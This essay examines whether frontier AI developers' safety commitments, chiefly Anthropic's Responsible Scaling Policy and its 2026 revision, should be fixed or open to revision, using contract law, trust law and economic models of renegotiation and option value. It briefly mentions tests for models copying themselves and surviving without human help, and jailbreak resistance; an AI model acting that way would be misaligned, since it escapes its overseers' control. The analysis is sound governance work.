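# The costs of making AI safety commitments impossible to renegotiate

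## What makes a safety commitment impossible to renegotiate

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and in some cases stop work if the safeguards are not ready. Most of these companies wrote their own safety commitments and can rewrite them. People disagree about whether they should keep that freedom. If a company can drop a commitment under pressure, the commitment may be worth little, but making it impossible to correct may lock in a mistake about a technology that few people understand well. The dispute is hard to follow without a precise definition of "cannot change," since very few promises of any kind fit that description.

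In September 2023 Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which contains the promise used here as a test case. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own lists of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to put the matching safeguards in place. Such a promise depends on a threshold, which is the measured capability, risk level or quantity of computation at which a promised safeguard or pause becomes due. One threshold in 2023 was a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that tested for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test again each time the effective computation behind a model grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests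 to trigger with a sixfold safety margin, so that training could continue between tests.

Suppose that a model trips the test while the security work is six months behind, and the managers want to carry on. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company's own board could release it from its commitment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external panel. (In remarks on the UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic called the policy a formal directive of the board, which ultimately answers to that Trust.) Staff would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, and the model was not close to the next level of risk, they would write new tests, take the amended policy through the board and resume training. This procedure is sensible when the test really was too cautious, but a company in a hurry would use it too.

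In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the research organisation GovAI. It did not need the consent of any customer, government or rival, because none of them was a party to the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the RSP as protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting".

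The RSP was the first safety framework, as developers' published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models are now usually called. METR, which introduced the idea, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and lists twelve companies that have one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the frameworks include capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include a policy for updating the framework.

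### Enforceable and fixed

People who want stronger commitments often ask for them to be both enforceable and fixed, without noticing that these differ. A commitment is enforceable if someone other than the developer can penalise or stop a breach. It is fixed if the developer cannot change it, either alone or through a renegotiation that is within practical reach. A renegotiation is a change to a commitment, agreed with whoever has the power to hold the developer to it.

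A commitment can be enforceable without being fixed. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state can therefore hold a developer to its framework, but the developer still writes and amends the text. If the framework requires a pause in training at a 50 per cent success rate, training past that point breaks the commitment. But the developer can raise the threshold to 70 per cent and then resume training without breaking it, unless another rule restricts amendments.

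A safety commitment can be nearly impossible to change and still be weakly enforced. For example, a company's charter might contain a safety clause that only a nine-tenths vote of shareholders can alter, while giving no outsider standing to sue over it. The directors could then ignore the clause at little risk.

A commitment with fixed wording and a fixed penalty still constrains the promisor little if the promisor alone decides what the wording covers. The person who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold usually works for the promisor. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". OpenAI's framework, in the passage that METR reproduces, leaves final decisions on release to the chief executive or a delegate, including whether to accept the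 remaining risk.

### Why the parties to a contract can undo it

The obvious way to fix a one-sided promise is to sign a contract with a second party. For example, two developers might promise each other to pause at a given threshold and include a clause that forbids amendments.

A clause forbidding amendments would not stop the parties from amending their agreement. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration*, a 1919 New York case, that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." An amendment is itself a contract, and the parties have the same power to make it as they had to make the original agreement, which it replaces.

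In *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered Cardozo's passage and partly departed from it. Rock Advertising rented offices in London under a licence that required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides. It fell more than £12,000 behind and argued that a credit controller had agreed by telephone to a schedule of later payments. The trial judge found that she had, but the Supreme Court held the new schedule invalid because it was not in writing. Lord Sumption, writing for four of the five judges, reasoned that people can bind themselves to a form for future changes, since nearly every contract restricts what its parties may do later.

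That ruling limits Cardozo's remark less than it may seem to. The clause governed only how the parties could change their deal. They could still have rewritten the payments, or removed the clause itself, in a signed document. Lord Briggs, who reached the same result on narrower grounds, pointed out that nobody doubts this, and on his account a contract stays binding for as long as either party wants it to.

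A contract protects each side if the other changes its mind, but not if both do. This is a serious weakness in a pact between AI developers. Two companies that were both late with their safeguards and losing customers to a third would want to be released from the pact at about the same time, and each could release the other.

### What takes that freedom away

Releasing someone from a promise by agreement requires the consent of everyone who holds a right under it. Two firms can agree quickly, but ten thousand holders of separate rights cannot in practice, and people who are absent cannot even in principle. In English trust law, for example, the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841) lets beneficiaries end a trust early if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to all of the property, and agree unanimously. If some beneficiaries are children or not yet born, the others cannot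 end the trust unless a court consents for those who cannot.

An AI safety pledge protects many people, most of whom would be absent from any renegotiation. Their absence makes the pledge hard to undo only if the law gives them rights and gives somebody the job of defending those rights. If the public has no legal right under the pledge, the company can change it without asking anyone.

When changing a commitment requires the consent of a trustee or public official, it matters whether that person has the power to give it. A trustee who may approve any change that seems reasonable is one more party to the negotiation. If the founding document obliges the trustee to refuse, there is nobody left to negotiate with. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less power over the company's Responsible Scaling Policy than either kind of trustee. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer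 propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, but the policy does not require the Trust's agreement. Since April 2026, it has required the Trust's approval on a smaller matter, Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

The remaining device is to make the commitment hard to amend. Private parties cannot release each other from a statutory requirement; as Lord Briggs observed, only the legislature can do that. A constitution is harder still to change. Henderson, an economist, suggests that one can see the US Constitution, together with the independent judges who enforce it, as a way to make government promises credible. Amending it ordinarily takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. His example depends on judges to enforce the text as well as on rules that make the text hard to change. Such rules work best when the voters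 do not share the promisor's reasons for wanting to escape the commitment. A company charter can also require a supermajority, but this is less effective because the shareholders who would vote on loosening a safety clause are often the people who would profit from it.

### A ladder of bindingness

The forms that a safety commitment can take run from a statement to the press up to a treaty between states.

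| Form | Example | Who can act on a breach | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | The voluntary commitments that Anthropic and other companies made at the White House in July 2023 | Critics and customers, as a rule | The company |
| Safety framework | The twelve frameworks in METR's survey | The same, unless a law adds a penalty | The company, by its own procedure |
| Board or trust approval | The rule that Anthropic's board must approve changes to the RSP | The board | The board |
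| Contract | Anthropic's agreements with distributors of its models | The other party, in court | Both parties together |
| Consent agreement with a state | OpenAI's undertakings to California's attorney general during its 2025 restructuring | The attorney general | The company and the attorney general together |
| Statute | California's SB 53 | The state | The legislature |
| Treaty | The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit | Other member states | The member states |

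Commitments that give outsiders more power over breaches are not always harder to change. A contract may be more enforceable than a board-approved framework but easier to change, because two executives can amend a contract faster than a company can take a new policy through its board and publish the differences. It also matters which party the contract binds. Anthropic's 2023 policy required its distribution contracts to hold the partner to the same or similar safety measures, so Anthropic could excuse a partner's lapse.

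More binding commitments can still be changed. An attorney general who has an agreement with a company can accept new terms, and a newly elected successor may view the old ones differently. If a court has made the agreement a court order, the company also has to persuade a judge. A legislature can amend a statute by ordinary majority. The Outer Space Treaty is hard to rewrite, but any member can leave it on a year's notice.

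Every form of commitment in the table can be changed somehow, so the definition of a fixed commitment is limited to agreements "within practical reach". A developer whose security work is running six months late is effectively bound if it would have to persuade a legislature to change the commitment in that time. It may not be bound over ten years if it has money for lobbying.

### Two ideas from economics

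Most arguments for binding a developer rest on time inconsistency, which occurs when a plan that is best when made is no longer what its maker wants to do when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can see that once the houses are built, the government's best option will be to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers then build levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses the same example, with relief payments to flood victims in place of dams.

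The formal version has two periods. The government chooses a policy for each, and people choose their early actions with an eye to the later policy. When the second period comes, those early actions are history. A government that does what is best from then on gives no weight to the influence that its later policy had on them. Write S for the social objective, x₁ and x₂ for people's early and late actions, and p₂ for the later policy. The term that the government leaves out is

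(∂x₁/∂p₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

Choosing policy afresh in each period gives the best result only if people's early actions don't respond to the later policy, or if changes in those actions have no overall effect on the objective, either directly or through what people do afterwards. Kydland and Prescott assume a government that means well and knows exactly what its policies will do, so their case for rules does not depend on ignorance or bad faith.

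Arguments for leaving a developer free usually appeal to option value, the value of being able to decide later, after learning more. Suppose a traveller buys a £100 train ticket for a meeting that has a one-in-four chance of being cancelled. The right to a full refund is worth £25 to her on average, so she should pay up to that much for it. The right would be worth nothing if she already knew the meeting would go ahead, or if she could not hear of a cancellation until the train had left. Option value therefore depends on uncertainty and on news that arrives in time to act on it, whereas the flood-plain problem can arise without either.

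## The case for commitments a developer cannot revise

Supporters of pledges that developers cannot revise expect the flood-plain problem to recur in AI. A company promises a pause while the pause is years away, then prefers to continue development when the time comes. Supporters also argue that staff prepare better for a deadline nobody can move, that outsiders can rely on a promise only if the developer will keep it when doing so is inconvenient, and that a pause under a firm pledge warns the public in a way that a report cannot. Each claim could be true even if the others are false, and some justify much less than a pledge that nobody can change.

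### Temptation when the pause comes due

In the earlier example, a developer's model has passed the 50 per cent test while its security work is six months behind. When the company wrote the pledge, a pause cost it nothing and the managers could think about the threshold with some detachment. By the time the model passes the test, the company has spent the money to train it, customers are waiting, and a rival may be weeks from releasing something similar. Stopping would certainly cost the company a lot of money, while carrying on might cause harm that would fall mostly on other people.

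The managers then have to decide whether the test was too cautious. It may have been, but they now badly want it to have been, and the evidence on dangerous capabilities is often ambiguous enough to let them think so. Like the government in Kydland and Prescott's model, a developer under pressure may abandon its plan, but it may also misread the facts.

Critics of Anthropic's 2026 revision think something like this happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, collects their reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and agrees with many of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of catastrophe from AI since the 2000s, wrote that AI companies promise expensive safety measures and renege "as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he could recall was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board, though Yudkowsky says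 Google did not honour its side of the deal. His claim rests on his own recollection, and he does not list cases.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as a reason for the change, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense to the company "if competitors are blazing ahead". A pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close, so a developer could give this reason nearly every time the pledge mattered.

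Competition seems to have eroded the pledge slowly, so the episode is weaker evidence of panic at a deadline. Anthropic changed the policy before breaking it, and Zvi gives the company credit for that. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Zvi, knew of staff discussions about a similar policy as early as January 2025, more than a year before the change.

How firm a pledge has to be depends on the pressure it must withstand. A delay is enough against a rush at the deadline: if any loosening took effect only after a year, managers could not use it to release the current model. A delay does much less against pressure that lasts for years. A financial penalty can fail because nobody can say years ahead what a release will be worth. A £50 million forfeit will deter a company that stands to lose £40 million by pausing, but not one that stands to lose £2 billion. The case for a fixed commitment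 is therefore strongest when the temptation is persistent and may exceed any penalty set in advance. Even then, it would be enough to give the decision to someone who does not share the temptation, if such a person exists and stays independent.

### Preparation before the deadline

A pledge can also affect what a developer does long before a pause comes due. Suppose that extra security engineers would cost £20 million and would cut the chance of missing the deadline from 50 to 10 per cent, and that a pause would cost £100 million. If a missed deadline always leads to a pause, the engineers save the company £40 million on average, so it hires them. If everyone expects the board to waive three pauses in four, they save only £10 million and the company does without them. In general, preparation pays when

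q × r × L > c,

where q is the chance that the company really pauses after missing the deadline, r is the reduction in the chance of missing it, L is the cost of the pause and c is the cost of preparing.

A board that wants its staff to prepare could resolve never to waive a pause, but such a resolution can fail. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) showed why, using the simpler case of an employer and a worker. The employer cannot see how hard the worker tries, only whether the result is good or bad. The worker dislikes risk in her pay. They sign a contract, the worker chooses her effort, and they may then renegotiate before either learns the result. Earlier models had assumed that the parties could rule out that renegotiation.

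In an invented example, hard work raises the chance of a good result from 40 to 80 per cent. The worker values pay of w pounds at √w, less 2 if she works hard, and she could get a value of 8 elsewhere. The cheapest contract that makes hard work worthwhile for her pays £121 for a good result and £36 for a bad one, or £104 on average. Once she has done the work, the variation in pay no longer motivates her and only exposes her to risk. A flat £100 would leave her equally well off and save the employer £4, so the employer offers it. But she can foresee this offer, and if she will get £100 whatever happens, she is better off not working hard.

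An employer who is sure that she worked hard will therefore always offer the flat payment, and she will always anticipate it. The working-paper version, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), explains how the two reach an equilibrium. The worker sometimes works hard for variable pay and sometimes slacks for a fixed wage, which is £64 in this example. The employer can't tell which she has done. If it makes the variable pay safer, a worker who slacked could claim the improved terms too, and it would have to raise her fixed wage to stop her. Each small step towards safer pay saves 8 units on a hard worker and costs 32 on a slacker. If x is the chance that she worked hard, the employer leaves the contract alone only when

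8x ≤ 32(1 − x), so that x ≤ 0.8.

The employer can count on the worker to work hard at most four times in five, unless it pays her more than it needs to. If both sides could rule out renegotiation, she would work hard every time.

In an AI developer, the board corresponds to the employer and the security team to the worker. Once the time for the work has passed, enforcing the penalty cannot change how much the team did, so waiving it looks sensible. The comparison is loose because a board waives a pause to release a product rather than to protect its staff from risk, and does so after it can see that the safeguards are missing. The theory gives a reason to expect less preparation, but no estimate of how much less.

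Economists also disagree about how general the result is. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that it holds when the employer makes the new offer, while models by Ma and by Matthews in which the worker makes it find no loss of effort. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, recover full effort even when the employer makes the offer. A worker who receives an offer can report it privately to the contract, which might be a program on a blockchain. The contract then improves or worsens her original terms at random, and only she sees the outcome. She accepts the employer's offer only if her original terms got worse. Renegotiation is still allowed, but this makes it so expensive for the employer that it never tries.

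The problem also depends on hidden effort. Fudenberg and Tirole cite an earlier result that renegotiation does no harm if each side knows the other's preferences whenever they might renegotiate and the worker can borrow and save freely. A board that checked security milestones every month would know far more about its team's effort than the employer in the model does. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would secure the preparation directly.

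Jolls (1997) draws on this kind of economics in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* to argue that both parties to a contract may gain from being held to it even if both later want to change it. She proposes that the law let at least sophisticated parties sign contracts they cannot modify. Schmitz, in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always Be Enforced?*, replies that society may do better if courts refuse to enforce such terms, even between rational and equally informed parties. The stronger party can use an unchangeable contract to build in inefficient terms that reduce the other's gains, and the prospect of renegotiation limits its power to do this.

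Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, doubts that many businesses want the immutable contracts Jolls offers. He found no reported English or American case in which anyone had asked a court to enforce a ban on modifying a two-party contract. He also describes a way to get nearly the same effect under existing law. The parties agree that if they ever modify the contract, the benefits will go to a trust with too many beneficiaries to buy off. No one appears to use this device, and Davis infers that demand is small.

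Two AI developers could use it to repair the pact described earlier, in which each could release the other from a promise to pause. If they agreed to loosen the threshold, they would owe the resulting profits to a trust for, say, a million people. They could still change the pact, but they would have little financial reason to. The low demand that Davis found among ordinary businesses is weak evidence about such a pact, because the people it protects do not sign it.

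Anthropic's policy suggests that a pledge can prompt preparation even if the developer can revise it. According to Zvi's summary of the company's own review, the policy led Anthropic to develop somewhat stronger safeguards and to implement those known as ASL-3, although the board could have amended the policy at any time. He credits commitments that were only "softly binding" and a habit of treating a breach as serious. He now fears that the company will invest too little because it no longer has to stop if it falls short. This fits the formula above, in which preparation is worthwhile once the chance of a pause exceeds one half.

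Making the pledge harder to change increases the penalty for missing the deadline, which encourages staff to do the security work but also to interpret the test results leniently. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic concluded its old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since the declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Making the pledge harder to change is safe only if someone outside the company, or at least outside the project, interprets the results.

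### Assurance for people who rely on the promise

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to a rival that does not. It might pause if it could be sure that the rival would too, so both could benefit from promises that hold under pressure. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this situation with a mathematical model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

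Two developers race over about 100 rounds for a prize that dwarfs anything they earn on the way. A safe developer pays a small cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but if it wins, it faces a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The model has a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Because the prize is so large, the outcome depends almost entirely on s and p. The players do better collectively if everyone is safe whenever

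p > 1 − 1/s,

but copying leads them to safety only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these limits, all the players would gain from safety but would still gradually move to unsafe work.

Han and colleagues then let the players commit to safety before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both players agree, and it carries a small fee. A player who breaks the commitment loses speed as a punishment, imposed either by the other player, who pays to do it, or by an institution. Players who never committed can take risks without punishment.

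At low risk, openly unsafe players dominated. In the lower part of the range where copying others leads players to make worse choices, players who committed, kept their word and punished cheats did best. At higher risk, players who were safe without any agreement took over. For comparison, a system that punished all unsafe work suppressed risk-taking at low risk, where players gained from it, and left more unsafe work in the middle range when punishment was inefficient. Voluntary commitments did better on both counts, although some cheats survived if punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

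This is a theoretical result, and Han and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration. A disaster in the model takes away the developer's winnings but does not affect the public, so the risk at which "everyone" gains from safety is the risk at which developers gain. The model also has no step at which players could amend a commitment or release each other from it. It therefore supports penalties for breaking a promise but does not address whether the parties should be able to change one. Its successful players promised safety only if the other side also committed, and worked unsafely whenever it refused.

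People other than competitors may also rely on a developer's promise. Zvi reproduces criticism that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, addressed to Anthropic staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh accused the company and its employees of presenting the old commitments as firmer than they turned out to be, and of using them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have considered stricter regulation. He thought it plausible that the company had also used them to win investment from people concerned about safety, but said he could not confirm this.

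Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in a way it could not later undo. He also pointed to an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, rebuked someone for saying that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger answers that he had described the policy's conditions but had never claimed they would stay the same.

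Thomas conceded that the company's early text and many employees' statements, including his own, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and he called this poor judgement. He thought the policy had played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than earlier talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He disputed the charge about regulation, because he saw the commitments as a way to get similar rules into law, and he declined to discuss fundraising. There is therefore reasonable evidence that people relied on the pledge in choosing where to work, but the claim about investors remains a suspicion.

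Williams and Freund accept most of Anthropic's reasons for the change, but they also worry about lost trust. People may now doubt its newer commitments, they write, and other companies may loosen their own policies without adding anything in return. They think a company that blames its retreat on competition should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone. Zvi and Habryka go further and want Anthropic to stop using the word "committed" altogether and say "intending" instead.

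Sceptics will also discount a promise from the first day if they know that the company can rewrite it. Yudkowsky said that he had never put the faintest credence in the policy, so he had no trust to lose. A promise can reassure sceptics only if they can inspect what makes it hard to change.

Yet these critics do not ask for a promise that nobody can change. Habryka called the old policy unworkable, and thought that Anthropic was right to abandon it and should still answer for breaking its word. Zvi wrote that essentially nobody wanted the company to carry out a senseless pause merely because it had promised one. Their complaint is about a promise that cost too little to break and that its makers had oversold. (Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies that a developer should not bind itself when it knows too little to choose the right commitment.)

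How much assurance people need depends on what they stand to lose. An employee who joined because of the pledge can resign if the company gives fair notice, though she cannot recover the years she spent there. A government that held off regulating can still legislate later. A competitor that has already paused cannot recover the lost months, so it needs the most protection, but a right to refuse any change would provide that protection. The public, which takes no part in any renegotiation, needs either terms that nobody can weaken or a representative with the power to refuse changes.

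### What a pause tells the public

A company that pauses because a model may be dangerous gives up months of sales, so faking that concern would be expensive. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would therefore have been a credible signal of serious risk, and might have pushed governments and rivals to act. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic may instead conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is unacceptably high and explain why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund expect a much weaker reaction to such a report. The company also writes these reports largely from its own evidence, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

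A threshold that halts development gives the public a definite moment to take notice. Without one, Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Zvi, fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows a little with each model and no single step causes alarm.

A firm pledge changes what a pause means. If the company has no choice, a pause shows that a model failed a test, not that the managers are frightened. Suppose outsiders think one new model in ten is dangerous, and that the test required by a fixed pledge would halt 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. Managers who were free to choose would halt only 30 per cent of dangerous models, because stopping is so costly, and perhaps 1 per cent of safe ones.

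| What outsiders see | Chance that the model is dangerous, fixed pledge | Chance that the model is dangerous, free choice |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 33% | 77% |
| The company carries on | 1% | 7% |

With these invented numbers, a voluntary pause is stronger evidence of danger than a pause required by a fixed pledge, but it would happen for only three in ten dangerous models. The fixed pledge raises more false alarms but misses far fewer dangerous models. It also makes the absence of a pause reassuring, which it hardly is when pausing is voluntary.

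The public might not take a forced pause as a warning. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a wider pause, but he thinks stopping because of the old policy would have been a mistake. He thinks others would have seen a company that had sabotaged itself with a careless promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Williams and Freund doubted that the pause would ever have come, because a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards.

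The signal works only if the company cannot quietly drop the pledge in the week before it would apply. A fixed commitment prevents that, but so would a rule requiring the company to publicly announce and explain any loosening months before it takes effect. The announcement would also serve as a warning, because outsiders could ask what the company expected its next model to do.

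## The case for keeping commitments open to revision

A developer that cannot drop a pledge cannot correct it either. This matters little if the pledge was right to begin with, but a great deal if the company wrote it years before anyone knew what the dangerous models would look like. Economists studying land and pollution worked out the value of being free to correct a decision. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 revision, has described what can go wrong inside a company when people treat its pledge as something that should not change.

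### The value of waiting for news

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied land that an owner could develop but never restore. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. According to *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986), both papers showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more about the land will undervalue leaving it alone and be too quick to develop it.

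Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam. For the first ten years, the dam would be worth £10 million more than the untouched valley. After that, the comparison depends on how much people come to value the valley. There is a 60 per cent chance that the dam will be worth £30 million more and a 40 per cent chance that it will be worth £40 million less, an expected gain of £2 million. A simple expected-value calculation therefore puts the total gain from building now at £12 million.

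But suppose the government will know in ten years which case it is in. If it waits, it can build in the good case and leave the valley alone in the bad one. That is worth 60 per cent of £30 million, or £18 million, so it should wait, even though it loses ten years' use of the dam.

Write U(a, θ) for the later payoff from action a when the facts turn out to be θ. To a government that has waited, the news is worth

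E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)],

which is the expected value of the best choice after learning, minus the value of the best choice it could make now for the later period. Here that is £18 million minus £2 million, or £16 million. To a government that has already flooded the valley the news is worth nothing, because it can no longer act on it. Quasi-option value, as Arrow and Fisher called it, is the difference between these two amounts, so in this example it is the full £16 million.

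Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, treats this sum as a tax on acting early. Building the dam at once would make sense only if it would earn more than £16 million in its first ten years. The tax equals the average loss from cases in which the government would undo the dam if it could (40 per cent of £40 million). It falls to zero if nothing the government might learn would make it regret building.

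If a company makes a safety commitment permanent, it cannot revise it when it learns more. For example, a company that permanently commits to pausing at a 50 per cent success rate on a test must keep to that rule even if it later learns that 50 per cent was the wrong figure or that the test measured the wrong thing.

Fisher and Hanemann add that the freedom to revise should affect the first decision too. A planner who adjusts to news but never expected any takes the same first step as one who fixes the whole plan at the start. To benefit fully from being able to revise, she has to choose the first step knowing that she can change the later ones. A developer that can revise its commitments could start with a very cautious threshold, because it could relax the threshold if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected. Karnofsky describes the reverse effect. He says that if he had thought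 of later revisions as many critics do, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy to begin with.

Option value can also be a reason for caution. Fisher and Hanemann considered pollution, where the irreversible mistake may be a failure to act. A government that cleans up a lake can let the pollution resume if it finds that the lake was in no danger. But if it waits too long, another species may take the trout's place and keep them from coming back, even in clean water. Option value therefore counts in favor of whichever action leaves more choices open. A developer can restart training after a pause, but it cannot recall a model that thieves have copied or undo the harm a released model has done.

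A company that keeps a pledge open to revision can correct a bad rule. But if it uses that freedom to release a dangerous model, everyone else loses the chance to contain it. The case for flexibility is therefore much stronger for changes the company could later reverse, such as a new test, than for changes that allow an irreversible release.

A pause is not fully reversible either, because a company that loses its lead may never regain it. A pause could also delay evidence of whether it was necessary. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whatever the planner does, but developers learn much of what they know about dangerous capabilities by building and testing models.

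### What Karnofsky saw at Anthropic

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies. He began advising Anthropic on its own policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025, and started pushing for the change a month later. When the new version appeared in February 2026, he explained his reasons at length, speaking for himself rather than the company. He was well placed to see what he describes but was also defending his own work for his employer.

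He calls a rigid commitment a double-edged sword because it makes the wrong decision harder if the people who wrote it anticipated the future well, but makes the right decision harder if they did not. He says he had always known of that danger but had come to think that good binding commitments were harder to write than he once believed.

Karnofsky describes one result of the old policy as a partial success. The policy's ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to make its models resist "jailbreaks", tricks users play to get help a model should refuse, such as help with biological weapons. This needed work from researchers, engineers, staff who handled customer complaints, and partner companies that offered the models on their own platforms. Many of them had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that a public goal backed by the leadership brought them together, and that Anthropic would not have got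 as far without something very like the policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The results on security were more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security faster, especially the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Staff disagreed about whether the standard required the company to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

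The old approach worked worst at the next level up, which covered models that could give more serious help with weapons of mass destruction or automate AI research. The requirements there were based on what would make the risk low, without settling whether a company could meet them. People generally took them to include protecting the model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or restrictions equivalent to a pause.

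He says the urgency of the earlier work then disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he would be faster trying to beat his personal best than the world record.

The earlier argument that a firm penalty encourages preparation holds only when the goal is within reach. In that argument's formula, preparation is worthwhile when q × r × L exceeds its cost, where r is how much preparation reduces the chance of missing the deadline. If the goal is out of reach, r is close to zero, so even a large penalty gives staff little reason to prepare.

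The prospect of a forced pause also affected how people assessed the models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have greatly damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done little to benefit the public. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

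Karnofsky's account is evidence of a temptation, but he does not identify any model that staff misjudged because of it. The account helps his case for the new policy, though it is also an uncomfortable thing for an employee to say about his company. The board could amend the old policy and eventually did. If a pledge that the board could change put this much pressure on staff, one that nobody could change would probably put more.

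### What Karnofsky expects from binding pledges

He also predicts that people who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, a habit often called "Goodharting" after the economist Charles Goodhart. He fears that burdensome rules with small benefits will turn people against safety work in general, including those inside a company who might otherwise have supported it.

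Karnofsky argues that a pledge to pause would restrain only careful companies. A company with little interest in safety would abandon the pledge once it began to hurt its business, leaving any company that kept its word to pause alone. He thinks some developers not far behind the leaders, whom he does not name, would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit staff. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for this problem, but many people still read Anthropic's policy as a promise to stop regardless of what others did.

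If Karnofsky is right about these companies, the argument from assurance is much weaker. In Han and colleagues' model, developers who promised safety on condition that the other side did too could do well. But making the careful developer's promise firmer achieves little if the other side does not want the deal. Karnofsky accepts that this could change, and says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk AI model if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

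He also doubts that a pause would persuade governments to act. A company may reach the point where it can't show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous, as he thinks happened to Anthropic with the ASL-3 threshold. If the company paused then, he expects most people would think it was raising a false alarm. He adds that a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is leading AI development than from one that has stopped competing.

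These predictions rest on Karnofsky's reading of politics and of companies he does not identify, so outsiders can hardly check them. They also mostly concern promises to pause training. A developer that stops training may lose its lead to a rival, but one that promises to test its models or publish the results gives up far less. The argument about careless rivals is a reason to avoid an unconditional pause, but it has little bearing on whether a company should be free to rewrite its other commitments.

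Anthropic now publishes a Roadmap of safety goals, which staff chose partly because they seemed achievable. The company no longer promises to delay its models if it misses a goal. Karnofsky expects the goals to motivate people anyway, because failure would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against staff in their performance reviews. He thinks the old policy motivated people mostly in the same way, but says he cannot be confident the new one will work.

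### Who decides that the facts have changed

In the dam example, the government that waits and the government that later decides want the same thing. A developer that revises its safety pledge is in a different position, because it judges whether the facts have changed and also gains from the revision. If it concludes that a threshold was too strict, it can release a profitable model, and if that conclusion is wrong, much of the harm falls on other people.

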